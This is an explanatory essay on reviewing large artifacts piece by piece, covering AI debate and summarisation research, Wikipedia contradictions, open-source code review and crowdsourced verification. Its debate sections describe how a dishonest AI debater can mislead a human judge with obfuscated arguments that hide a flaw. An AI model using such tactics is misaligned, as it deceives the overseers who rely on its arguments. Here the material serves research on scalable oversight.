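In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI divided the work as well as the review. They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for it to read at once. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. People could supervise each step without having read the book. The researchers estimated that collecting feedback for whole books would cost more than 50 times as much per example.

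The supervisors compared each summary only with the text the model received at that step. A summary of summaries could therefore be faithful to its source but still wrong about the book.

For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one. On a scale of 1 to 7, just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15 per cent scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were clearly worse than those written by people. Scores for whole books were also lower than scores for any separate step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

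Some errors came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. The researchers also note that even accurate summaries can lose a main theme of the book, such as growing love or resentment, when each sign of it is too minor to mention in a chapter summary. Current models can read a whole novel at once, but the same loss can occur with any artifact that is still too large for one reader.

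In a newer proposal, *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025), a powerful AI planner would divide tasks that are too complex for people to judge. An AI system of roughly human ability would solve and judge the subtasks, and the planner would put the solutions together. The proposal's central assumption, which the researchers call "part-to-complete generalization", is that if the planner learns to produce subtasks whose solutions people would approve of, it will also combine those solutions in ways people would approve of.

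They give a counterexample themselves, in which an AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits a group of friends. It has three harmless functions. One asks a person for their preferred restaurants, another finds a restaurant everyone likes, and the third books a table. A sensible program uses them in that order, but a bad one books a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one that suits everybody. If six friends each name three restaurants and none overlap, the bad program makes 18 bookings.

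Anyone who read the few lines that call the three functions would see the mistake, so those lines need a reviewer too. Reviewing them gets harder as the number of parts grows. Mai and colleagues warn that making subtasks very simple makes them harder to combine. They suggest making subtasks about as complex as a person can understand, limiting how the planner may combine them, and having someone judge a summary of the complete solution. They haven't tested any of this, and their assumption remains a hypothesis.

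### Errors that nobody can locate

Reviewers may also know that something is wrong without being able to say where. Research on AI debate, a supervision method in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge, revealed this problem. The debaters divide their arguments into smaller claims, choose one to dispute and divide it again, until the disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle. The judge reads only a small part of each argument, so the method relies on an honest debater being able to find the false claim in a dishonest argument.

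Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), report that people who practised this kind of debate on physics problems found a way to defeat it. A dishonest debater keeps adding relevant claims that sound reasonable but each have only about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. After ten such claims, the chance that all are true is roughly one in a thousand. The argument almost certainly contains an error, but even the person who wrote it doesn't know which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

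They illustrate this with prime numbers. A quick test can establish that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater could still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factors below some value X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But to keep identifying a false claim as the ranges shrink, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which may be practically impossible.

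A judge might learn to distrust that argument, but Barnes and Christiano saw no general way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are long and complicated. Almost every step in an obfuscated argument is right, so a judge who checks a few steps will usually find no errors, just as in an honest argument. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 20 at random finds it 2 per cent of the time. They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion wrong.

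In fragment review, somebody reads every step, but this doesn't help much if reviewers can't be sure enough about each one. In some of the honest arguments they examined, Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to decide correctly, and thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply to this problem, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. A debate proceeds as follows.

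1. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and divides her argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until it is simple enough for human judgement to settle.

Alice scores points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors. Suppose one of five subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each an 80 per cent chance of being true and still say that the argument as a whole fails. Alice can't reliably predict whether any given estimate is too high or too low, so Bob can defeat the argument without locating the flaw.

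Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win with a suitable argument, and that for any dishonest strategy of Alice's, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers does well against it on average. The proof assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim in her own argument and that the human judgements at the bottom are correct. It guarantees performance across many questions, but not the right result on each one. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

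The most restrictive assumption is stability, which limits how much small errors can affect the conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong. The way an earlier version of the proof defined stability caused an error, which three of its authors later corrected.

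If a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If the conclusion requires all of *q* subclaims to be true, *ρ* is *q*. For example, if 100 subclaims each have a 1 per cent chance of being false, the errors could be distributed so that exactly one subclaim is false every time, which would make the conclusion wrong every time.

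Bob can defeat a correct but unstable argument by raising small doubts about many of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and argue that people should distrust conclusions that depend precisely on many uncertain judgements. That is sensible for scientific evidence, but a correct program or specification often depends on every part being right.

Practical tests are at an early stage. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long passages of text. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, and in a sample debate they stayed near 50 per cent. The prover hardly changed its behaviour and often produced subclaims unrelated to the claim they were meant to support.

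Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, not just to scale. Their experiment can't establish that, because the models were weak, the debates were shallow and the feedback was unreliable. They didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and they don't regard their results as refuting the theory.

Debate has done better in tests that didn't use the prover-estimator rules. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped a weaker AI judge on code, logic and mathematics more than consultancy did, where a single model argues for one answer. The benefit appeared only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

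### How much depends on each part

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that avoids several of the limitations of prover-estimator debate. Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or randomly picks a subclaim to debate further, using probabilities calculated from the joining rule.

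Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a question support her, when at most half do. She must then have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob picks one of those at random, the chance that she misrepresented it is at least one in four. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single misrepresented paper could give her the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

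The method gives honest debaters a winning strategy on each question, though Bob may need many attempts to catch a lie. In a debate with *d* levels, each attempt has at least a 1 in *ρ*ᵈ chance of success. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and *ρ* equal to 4, that chance is at least 1 in 64, even though the argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

That saving disappears when every part has to be right, because *ρ* then equals the number of subclaims and Bob may have to search nearly the whole argument. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better. So an organisation that accepts an artifact only when every fragment passes can't expect clever debate rules to spare it most of the reading, unless it knows more about how the fragments are built.

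Designers can reduce the sensitivity by adding redundancy. Suppose a plant has three shutdown systems, and each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that reviewers missed. If the plant needs all three to be safe, the chance that faults make it unsafe could be as high as 3 per cent. If any two are enough, *ρ* falls from 3 to 1.5 and the chance is at most 1.5 per cent, even if the faults have a common cause.

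## Evidence from Wikipedia and open-source software

Thousands of people write and check Wikipedia and large open-source programs in pieces. The records of this work are public, so researchers can count some of the errors that remain after years of it. It is harder to tell from the records why those errors remain, because people mostly choose what to check or are given it for a reason, rather than being assigned it at random.

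### Edits and patches

On Wikipedia, the unit of work is an edit to an article. Anyone can edit almost any article, and most edits appear immediately, without a second person's approval. Other editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a wrong date is harder to notice and may stay much longer. Editors can also request a formal review of a single article, for example when they nominate it for "featured" status, Wikipedia's highest grade.

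Open-source projects mostly review individual patches. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, each patch goes to someone responsible for the module (part of the program) that it changes. Patches that change how modules interact also need a "super review", according to *Investigating Code Review Quality* by Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues. At the time of the study, only 30 senior developers could give one, while the largest module alone had 162 ordinary reviewers. A Mozilla patch has at least one sign-off, whereas most Wikipedia edits have none.

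### Contradictions between Wikipedia articles

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. They randomly sampled 700 facts from the English version as of 1 November 2024. Each fact was a short statement that could be checked by itself, such as a date of birth. Their software, CLAIRE, used a language model to search other articles for contradictions. It flagged 44 of the 700 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia.

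The estimated share of contradictory facts in the English Wikipedia is 3.3 per cent, with a 99 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.0 per cent. The researchers call this a lower bound because the count leaves out any contradictions that CLAIRE missed. Even at 1.6 per cent, the English Wikipedia would have about 38 million contradictory facts.

The researchers also built a collection of 955 facts from articles that Wikipedia's volunteers consider especially important. CLAIRE's published scores imply that it caught about 86 per cent of the known contradictions in this collection. But the researchers had found those contradictions with similar software, so CLAIRE probably misses a larger share of contradictions in general. The 331 contradictory facts in the collection were of the following types.

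| Type of contradiction | Share |
|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by one | 23.0% |
| Numbers that differ by more | 31.7% |
| Statements that can't both be true | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Identity of a person, place or organisation | 6.0% |
| Classification | 2.1% |
| Location | 1.2% |

Many of these are probably local errors. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article says he was born in February 1902, which would make him 34. Someone with a reliable biography of Costa could have corrected the first article without opening the second.

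Other contradictions are harder to spot because the evidence is spread over several articles. The article on Egyptian hieroglyphs dated the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. A second article traced that sentence to the tomb of Seth-Peribsen and dated it to the 28th or 27th century, which is compatible with the first. A third dated a sentence from that tomb to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. The first and third articles conflict, but as with the three valves, a reader needs all three to see it, because only the second shows that the other two are about the same sentence.

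The 3.3 per cent therefore includes both local and interaction errors. It also doesn't measure how many errors fragment review lets through, because many Wikipedia articles have never been systematically reviewed.

Semnani and colleagues report that contradictions are more common in some subjects than in others. They give figures of 17.7 per cent for history, 16.9 for everyday life, 14.3 for society and social sciences, 9.4 for technology and 5.6 for mathematics. All five are well above the overall rate of 3.3 per cent, so they probably measure something different from that rate. They may be each subject's share of the contradictions, in which case the figure for mathematics could be low only because Wikipedia contains fewer facts about it.

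A statement can match one Wikipedia article and conflict with another. One article says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another dates the title's creation to 1492. A fact-checker who reads only the first article will miss the conflict. This example comes from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking software. According to researchers, Wikipedia also contains evidence against 7.3 per cent of the claims that FEVEROUS labels as supported by Wikipedia.

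### Helping editors look across articles

Semnani and colleagues then asked eight experienced editors to look for contradictions in two articles each, with 30 minutes per article. For one article, the editors used a browser extension that ran CLAIRE and highlighted suspicious statements. For the other, they could use any other tools, including search engines and chatbots. On average, they found 64.7 per cent more contradictions per hour with the extension.

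The study had only eight participants, and the researchers chose articles they already knew contained several contradictions. In a typical article, editors would probably spend more of their time on false alarms. In the random sample, 21 of CLAIRE's 44 warnings were wrong, and one participant reported feeling "very annoyed" by each mistake. In another participant's article, the software treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive and so flagged a whole list of buildings.

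The improvement is still plausible. One participant said that, without the extension, it was hard to find articles with overlapping information. The extension did this for participants by choosing which fragments to read together.

If CLAIRE flagged facts throughout the English Wikipedia at the same rate as in the sample, it would produce about 150 million warnings that people would still have to check. The paid annotators who helped build the collection took an average of 6.5 minutes to judge a fact, even with the relevant passages laid out for them. At that speed, checking all the warnings would take about 16 million hours.

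### When more editors help

Wilkinson and Huberman found that Wikipedia's featured articles, those rated its best, had substantially more editors than others, even after allowing for popularity. But Kittur and Kraut later found, in 2008, that the benefit of extra editors depended on how they coordinated. Direct discussion improved articles with few editors but harmed those with many. Having a small core of people do most of the editing worked better for large groups.

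Kittur, Lee and Kraut (2009), in *Coordination in Collective Intelligence*, examined which kinds of work benefit from more people. They collected 4,601 suggestions for improvement from formal reviews of 230 Wikipedia articles. They separated problems that can be fixed in isolation, such as a missing reference or an awkward sentence, from those that require attention to much of the article, such as a biased tone, poor organisation or an inconsistent style.

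Articles with more editors had a larger share of problems of the second kind. At an average concentration of work among editors, this share rose by about 1.6 percentage points each time the number of editors doubled. It rose faster when the editors had contributed about equally, and hardly at all when a few had done most of the work. The researchers suggest that the core editors provide an outline and a common understanding, which let many others add to the article without getting in each other's way.

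These problems only roughly approximate interaction errors. About half of those in the second group concerned conventions, such as date formats, and few were outright contradictions. The measure is a share, so it would also rise if extra editors added missing references and made nothing else worse.

A smaller part of the study avoids that difficulty by measuring coverage and readability separately in 20 articles about American rock singers. Articles with more editors scored higher on a computer's count of their content, but human ratings of how much they covered showed no clear improvement. People also rated these articles slightly less readable, though that difference could be due to chance.

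Even so, the results suggest that members of a crowd can correct spelling and dates independently, but need a small core of people to keep the parts consistent. In a large specification, that core could be responsible for the overall structure and shared definitions.

### Many eyes

A well-known argument for open-source software is Linus's law, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The programmer Eric Raymond stated it in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* and named it after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. In Raymond's longer version, if a project has enough testers and fellow developers, someone will quickly understand almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

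Testers and users run the assembled program, so they can run into errors that no reviewer of a single patch could see. The law is also about solving problems that have already been found, and a project could do that very well while its reviewers let many bugs through. As with Google's codebase, a reliable program is therefore only weak evidence that fragment review works.

The number of parts a bug involves may matter as much as the number of people looking. *Open Source Vulnerabilities* (2022), a security vendor's article in The Hacker News, gives the example of flaws that can make a program use too much memory or processing time. These often involve more than one function, or look like intended behaviour. The vendor suggests that developers are slightly better at finding missing input checks, which usually involve a few lines in one function. This is consistent with local errors being easier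 to catch, but the difference seems to be small, and the vendor sells tools for the problem it describes.

### Reviewed code and later defects

If patch review works, the parts of a program that receive more of it should have fewer defects later, other things being equal. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tested this on four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which are used for graphics and image analysis. For each component (a directory of code), the researchers measured the share of recent changes that had been reviewed and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release.

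In Qt 5.0.0, 90 per cent of all components had a review for every change, as did 87 per cent of the components that turned out to have defects. The defective components were therefore close to typical, so the 87 per cent figure is not by itself evidence that review failed.

| Release | Share with defects, all changes reviewed | Share with defects, some changes unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
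| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Fully reviewed components had fewer defects in both versions of Qt, though the difference was statistically significant only in Qt 5.1.0. VTK had too few fully reviewed components to show much. In ITK, fully reviewed components had more defects, but only 8 of its 352 changes lacked a review, so it is also a poor test.

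The results were different when the researchers controlled for other characteristics of each component, such as its size and earlier defects. A higher share of reviewed changes then predicted fewer defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but not reliably in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK. The link is not secure, because the releases in which it appears depend on the method of analysis.

How the reviews were conducted predicted defects more consistently. McIntosh and colleagues looked only at fully reviewed components, which left three releases with enough data. In all three, components had more defects when more of their changes were approved without discussion. Defects were also more common in Qt 5.0.0 components where authors approved more of their own changes, and in Qt 5.1.0 components where reviewers approved more changes faster than 200 lines an hour. A quick approval without comment may mean that nobody read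 the code carefully, or that the code was simple.

Nine of the worst components were in a part of Qt that handles serial port communication, and each had at most a tenth of its changes reviewed. Much of this code came from an experimental area with looser rules. It was probably less mature than the rest and might have had more defects regardless of review.

### The same measures at Sony

Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, repeated the analysis on a Sony Mobile smartphone software project with about 1,000 developers. The share of changes reviewed did not help predict which components would have defects. Neither did the amount of discussion, the speed of review or how often developers approved their own changes.

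Interviews with the developers suggest why. Many of them worked in the same building and discussed code in person, so they might have thoroughly discussed a change that had no written comments. How quickly they approved a change depended largely on its priority. The measures may have missed much of the reviewing, so the result is not good evidence that review was useless.

Other measures did predict defects at Sony. Components had fewer defects when authors revised their changes more before the changes were merged, and when Sony's own developers had written more of the code, a finding particularly relevant to fragment review. Components had more defects when authors had tested their own work. Some of these links could be chance, because the researchers tried many measures.

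About 30 per cent of the components came from outside, for example Google's Android. Sony's engineers checked carefully where outside changes conflicted with their own code, but often overlooked changes that merged cleanly. Merging software typically reports a conflict when two people have edited the same lines, so a clean merge does not show that the changes work together. One project manager warned that "things go wrong when different systems are combined", however good the reviews of the outside code had been. The manager pointed out that the other organisations had different tests and approval criteria. Two approvals may therefore mean different things, and neither may cover the combined code.

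### Bugs that reviewers approved

At Mozilla, 54 per cent of 28,127 reviews from 2013 approved a change that later turned out to have introduced a bug, according to Kononenko and colleagues. They attributed each bug to the earlier changes that had last touched the lines removed or replaced by its fix. Previous studies with similar methods had estimated that 30 and 42 per cent of changes at Mozilla were faulty.

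The 54 per cent figure is not the share of bugs that reviewers missed, because it leaves out all the bugs they caught and counts a change with one bug the same as a change with five. Mozilla's records also mix repairs with requests for new features, so some of the "fixes" may have replaced code that worked as intended. And the method doesn't separate bugs the reviewer could have seen in the patch from those they couldn't. It may count a patch that was wrong only because of something in another module the same way as a patch with an obvious slip.

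Reviewers let through more bugs when patches were larger, when they had less experience and when they had more reviews waiting. They let through fewer when more developers joined the discussion. These factors, together with others such as the priority of the work, explained only 12 to 17 per cent of the variation.

After allowing for the other factors, patches that had a super review were about 14 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug. These patches affect the core of the program or the connections between modules, so they should be riskier than average. That makes the result more convincing, because the added risk would be expected to make super reviews look less effective than they are. But super reviewers are also very experienced and give the patch an additional reading, so the benefit may not come from their attention to how modules interact.

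The link between long queues and missed bugs was weak in 2013, but it could matter more now that AI can write patches. A project's maintainers have to review every patch, however little effort it took to write. If AI tools double the number of patches and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers must either let the queue grow or spend half as long on each patch. Ammann foresees this problem for AI agents in general.

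### Files with many contributors

If code is safer when more people examine it, files that many people have worked on should have fewer security flaws. Meneely and Williams (2009) examined this in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as distributed by the company Red Hat. *Strengthening the empirical analysis* (2010) extended the work to the programming language PHP and to Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Meneely brought the results together in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011).

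Only about 3 per cent of recently changed files in the Linux kernel and Wireshark, and about 6 per cent in PHP, had a vulnerability that was discovered after release. Files that six or more developers had changed were more likely to have one.

Meneely also mapped who worked with whom by linking any two developers who had changed the same file within a month. Files were more likely to be vulnerable if they connected groups of developers who otherwise rarely worked together. One possible reason is that neither group knew what the other was assuming. If so, organisers should look especially closely at fragments where separate teams' work meets.

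These studies count the people who changed a file, not the people who reviewed it. Each contributor may catch mistakes but may also introduce them, so the results don't directly contradict Linus's law. They do show that having many contributors doesn't guarantee security.

Files with more contributors may have more vulnerabilities because they are changed more often, rather than because more people work on them. Suppose every change to a file has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a vulnerability, whoever makes it. A file with 5 changes then has about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a file with 60 changes has about a 45 per cent chance. The second file will usually have more contributors as well, so the number of contributors will correlate with vulnerabilities even though having more contributors does no harm. Important files may also attract more attackers and security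 researchers, who find flaws that would have gone unnoticed in an obscure file.

The same problem, called confounding, affects nearly all of this evidence. Difficult code attracts more reviewers and more discussion because people expect trouble. At Mozilla, for example, reviewers who commented more let through more bugs, but their comments probably didn't cause the bugs. This can make a helpful review look useless. Neglected code can make review look more helpful than it is, because experimental work may get little review and also have many defects for other reasons.

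Researchers can adjust for the size of a file or its earlier defects, but they have no good measure of how hard the file is to get right. A project could avoid this problem by choosing some patches at random for an extra review, much as Porter's team varied the number of reviewers at Lucent. To learn about interaction errors, the project would have to ask the extra reviewer to read the patch together with the code that depends on it.

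## Crowds that verify through small tasks

Wikipedia's editors and open-source reviewers mostly check what interests them or what they are responsible for. Other projects divide the checking in advance into tasks so small that people with no training in the subject can do them. The harm a wrong answer does depends on what the project does with the answers.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the most ambitious of these projects, Crowd Sourced Formal Verification, which turned questions about software into free online games. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program is free of certain errors, which takes specialists a long time. Dean, Guarino and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned in Game Development for Crowdsourced Software Formal Verification*, give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose 9,000 lines took 11 person-years to verify. At that rate,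 verifying the 8.9 million lines of the January 2008 Linux kernel would have taken all of the world's estimated 4,000 experts nearly three years, during which Linux grew by another 4.5 million lines.

### From a program to a puzzle

*Verification Games* (Dietl, Dietzel and colleagues, 2012) described a prototype called Pipe Jam. The player sees large and small balls rolling down a network of wide and narrow pipes. Large balls get stuck in narrow pipes. Some pipes have a fixed width, and the player changes the widths of the others until every ball gets through.

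Each pipe represents a variable in a Java program, and its width represents a property such as whether the variable can be null, a special value meaning that nothing is there. Programs often crash when they use a null value as if it were an object. A large ball represents a value that may be null, and a wide pipe represents a variable that is allowed to hold such a value. A fixed narrow section marks a place where the program needs an actual object.

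Suppose a program looks up a customer, stores the result in a variable called `customer`, and then reads the customer's address. If the lookup might find nobody, a large ball rolls into the `customer` pipe, which has a fixed narrow section further down. The ball gets stuck at the top if the player makes the pipe narrow, and at the fixed section if they make it wide. The puzzle has no solution because the program has a bug. If the lookup always finds somebody, the ball is small and a narrow pipe solves the puzzle.

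The complete process works as follows.

1. Software converts a program, and the property to be proved, into puzzles. Each method (a named routine) becomes one network of pipes, and each class (a group of related methods) becomes one level of the game.
2. Players choose the widths.
3. Software turns the widths into annotations, which are labels in the code such as `@NonNull` for a variable that is never null.
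4. A type-checker, a program that tests whether every line is consistent with the labels, examines the annotated code.
5. If the type-checker finds a conflict, an expert decides whether the program has a bug or is safe for a reason that the type-checker can't handle.

The fragments are also connected. All the pipes for one variable have the same width, even in different networks, so solving one network can spoil another, and a player sometimes has to go back and change an earlier level. The software can enforce the shared width because it has a list of every place a variable appears. People who divide up a specification written in ordinary language rarely have such a complete list.

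A wrong answer from a player can't make a false proof pass, because the type-checker rechecks every line. For example, if a player labels `customer` as never null when the lookup may find nobody, the type-checker rejects the line that stores the result. The mistake wastes the player's time and perhaps an expert's, but it doesn't lead anyone to approve a faulty program. The organisers therefore don't need to know whether a player is competent or wait for several players to agree.

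The game allows players to cheat in one way, by placing a buzzsaw that cuts large balls down to small ones. With enough buzzsaws, a player can solve any level. In the program, each buzzsaw becomes an assumption that the type-checker accepts without proof. Players lose a lot of points for using buzzsaws, and Dietl and colleagues planned to have a programmer inspect the code wherever many players, or a single player with a good record, had used a buzzsaw.

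The proof also depends on work that players never see. Somebody has to choose the right property and correctly label the outside libraries the program uses. If an expert labels a library routine as never returning null when it sometimes does, the type-checker will accept code that can crash. The type-checker must also be sound, meaning it never accepts a program it should reject. While improving their tools, the researchers found that any type system with a certain combination of features was unsound, a problem nobody had described before.

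### What the players proved

*Verification Games* (2016), the University of Washington team's final report, states that more than 7,000 people played Pipe Jam's successors, Flow Jam and Paradox, and submitted over 50,000 solutions. At one point, people had played about 100,000 levels of Flow Jam but submitted only 3,300 solutions, often because they left halfway through. Paradox therefore saved a player's arrangement whenever the score improved, and later players could continue from it. The score showed which arrangement had the fewest conflicts, so the designers didn't need a vote.

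The team's main target was Hadoop-common, 100,000 lines of Java from a widely used system for processing large amounts of data. The researchers completed four proofs about it, and only the last used players. For the first, experts wrote the annotations by hand to prove that attackers could not slip operating system commands into the program's input, and they found five bugs. The second, also annotated by hand, covered text formatting and exposed one more bug. Software produced the annotations for the third, which covered rules about which parts of the program may use the same data at once. The fourth repeated the first with annotations from players, after the team had corrected many bugs.

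The team also timed two developers on Nexus-SS, a program of about 46,000 lines. Each had to prove that the code contained no hard-coded passwords or keys. The developer who started from scratch needed 45 minutes, including 38 minutes of manual work. The one who started with the players' 23 annotations needed 4 minutes, including 1 minute of manual work, because all 23 were correct.

The saving is large, but the comparison involved one program and one developer in each condition. It also left out the players' time and the work of labelling libraries. More importantly, it didn't test whether players were needed. Dietl and colleagues had pointed out that when a puzzle can be solved without buzzsaws, a computer can solve it very quickly by widening every pipe that a large ball can reach. They hoped people would do better on programs that can't be verified without assumptions, by finding solutions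 that use the fewest buzzsaws. Nexus-SS probably wasn't such a program, since the developer only had to confirm the annotations. The University of Washington team left comparing players with fully automatic solvers to future research.

StormBound, another of DARPA's games, provides better evidence that players added something. Its players looked for patterns in magical energy, which represented the values of variables recorded while a program ran. Of the 10,650 people who tried it, 2,048 finished enough of the tutorial to contribute. Dean and colleagues report that automatic tools could at first complete about 19 per cent of the verification work on a 300,000-line code base. Improvements to the tools added 15 percentage points and the players added another 15, which left about half the work undone.

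These percentages refer to properties checked in isolation, not across the whole code base, so interaction errors could remain. StormBound's designers acknowledged this weakness.

StormBound's players also made 142,711 valid assertions about the code, many of which didn't help to prove anything. It could take days to find out whether an assertion was useful, so players couldn't learn from the game when they were wasting their effort. DARPA's *Crowd-sourced Formal Verification Program Generates Thousands of Software Annotations* (2015) reports that players produced "hundreds of thousands" of annotations across the first set of games, a figure that is hard to interpret for the same reason. An automatic checker keeps bad answers out of the proof, but somebody still has to pay to process them.

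Some levels in Monster Proof, StormBound's successor, might have no solution, so players could declare a level unsolvable and bet on it. Anyone who later solved the level collected the bet. If three players declared it unsolvable, the organisers set it aside for an expert to examine.

DARPA required the games to conceal the source code, as SRI International's *Crowd-Sourced Help with Emergent Knowledge for Optimized Formal Verification (CHEKOFV)* (2016) explains. SRI's first game, Xylem, presented the variables in a program's loops as the flowers and leaves of imaginary plants. Players described patterns in how the plants grew, and these became candidates for invariants, which are conditions that hold every time the loop repeats. A pattern can fit every example a player saw and still fail on others, so verification software had to check each candidate.

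This secrecy bothered many players more than it affected the verification software. Dean and colleagues found that the keenest players were usually interested in the underlying science, and several teams made the purpose of the work clearer in their second games.

### Proofreading one page at a time

Volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders turn old books into free ebooks for the online library Project Gutenberg. They have no automatic way to check whether a page is right. Software first converts scanned pages into text, with mistakes such as "arid" for "and". A volunteer then corrects the text of one page against its scan. According to a long-standing volunteer's post on the Distributed Proofreaders blog (2026), a book goes through three rounds of proofreading and two of formatting, and then one person assembles it.

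At Distributed Proofreaders, each volunteer works on the previous volunteer's text, and the new version replaces it. Only volunteers who have qualified can work in the second and third rounds. To test whether this restriction makes a difference, volunteers put one book of about 150 pages through the first round three times. The project's *Confidence in Page Tests* compares the result with that of the usual process for the same book.

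| Known errors left | Usual three rounds | First round done three times |
|---|---|---|
| Before proofreading | 274 | 274 |
| After one round | 73 | 73 |
| After two rounds | 18 | 18 |
| After three rounds | 9 | 10 |

Three rounds that anyone could join did about as well as the usual sequence. The two versions of the second round started from the same text, so comparing them also shows whether proofreaders tend to miss the same errors. Each version found 55 of the 73 remaining errors. They found 40 of the same errors, and about 41 would be expected if their misses were independent.

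That is encouraging, but the list covers only one book and includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed. It also leaves out more than 2,400 corrections to dashes, ellipses and hyphens at the ends of lines. One volunteer objected that some of these matter because a stray hyphen makes a word impossible to find by searching.

A separate check covered 1,241 pages from several projects that had finished the second or third round. It found 100 significant errors, or one for every 12 pages, although more than 99.99 per cent of the characters were correct. At that rate, a 300-page book would contain about 24 errors. The rate varied from one error in 66 pages to one in fewer than six. The worst group was French books, mostly because of accented letters.

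Volunteers keep making changes even after many rounds of proofreading. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* reports an experiment in which volunteers put a book through the first round ten times. They altered about 1 word in 1,000 on the fourth pass, but nearly 8 in 1,000 on the eighth. On the tenth, they found no errors left over from the scanning software, yet still altered almost 4 words in 1,000. Many of the later changes concerned dashes and ellipses, which different volunteers handled differently. On the sixth pass, one person changed many ellipses against the project's instructions. Nearly half of the new notes volunteers left on the tenth pass were about other people's notes.

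The earlier formula for errors left after repeated reviews assumes that nobody adds new ones. That is reasonable when reviewers only report problems, but less so when they can edit the text. Because edits can introduce errors, a project can't simply repeat the review until nobody changes anything. Analysts at Distributed Proofreaders considered accepting only changes that two volunteers had made separately, which would reject many unnecessary changes but also many corrections that only one volunteer had made.

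After the rounds, the person who assembles the book, called a post-processor, goes through the whole text in order. Some post-processors read every word, while others skim the text and compare it with the scans, according to Distributed Proofreaders' *Guiguts 2 PP Process Checklist*. The book then often goes to smooth readers. These volunteers read it as they would any other book and mark whatever interrupts the flow, without comparing it with the scans, according to the organization's *Smooth Reading FAQ*.

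Smooth readers and page proofreaders are good at finding different errors. If a line is missing where one page meets the next, a smooth reader will probably notice that the sentence makes no sense. But if the software has turned 1814 into 1874, the sentence may still make sense, and only someone with the scan can be sure the number is wrong.

### Giving workers a view of the whole

One person can read the whole assembled book. For larger objects, researchers have tried giving each worker a summary of the rest. In *Context Trees* (2014), Verroios and Bernstein asked crowd workers to judge how important each scene was in a short story and a film. Workers first summarised small pieces, and others combined those summaries in a tree until one covered the whole work. The summaries then went back down the tree, so that workers judging a single scene knew roughly where it fitted.

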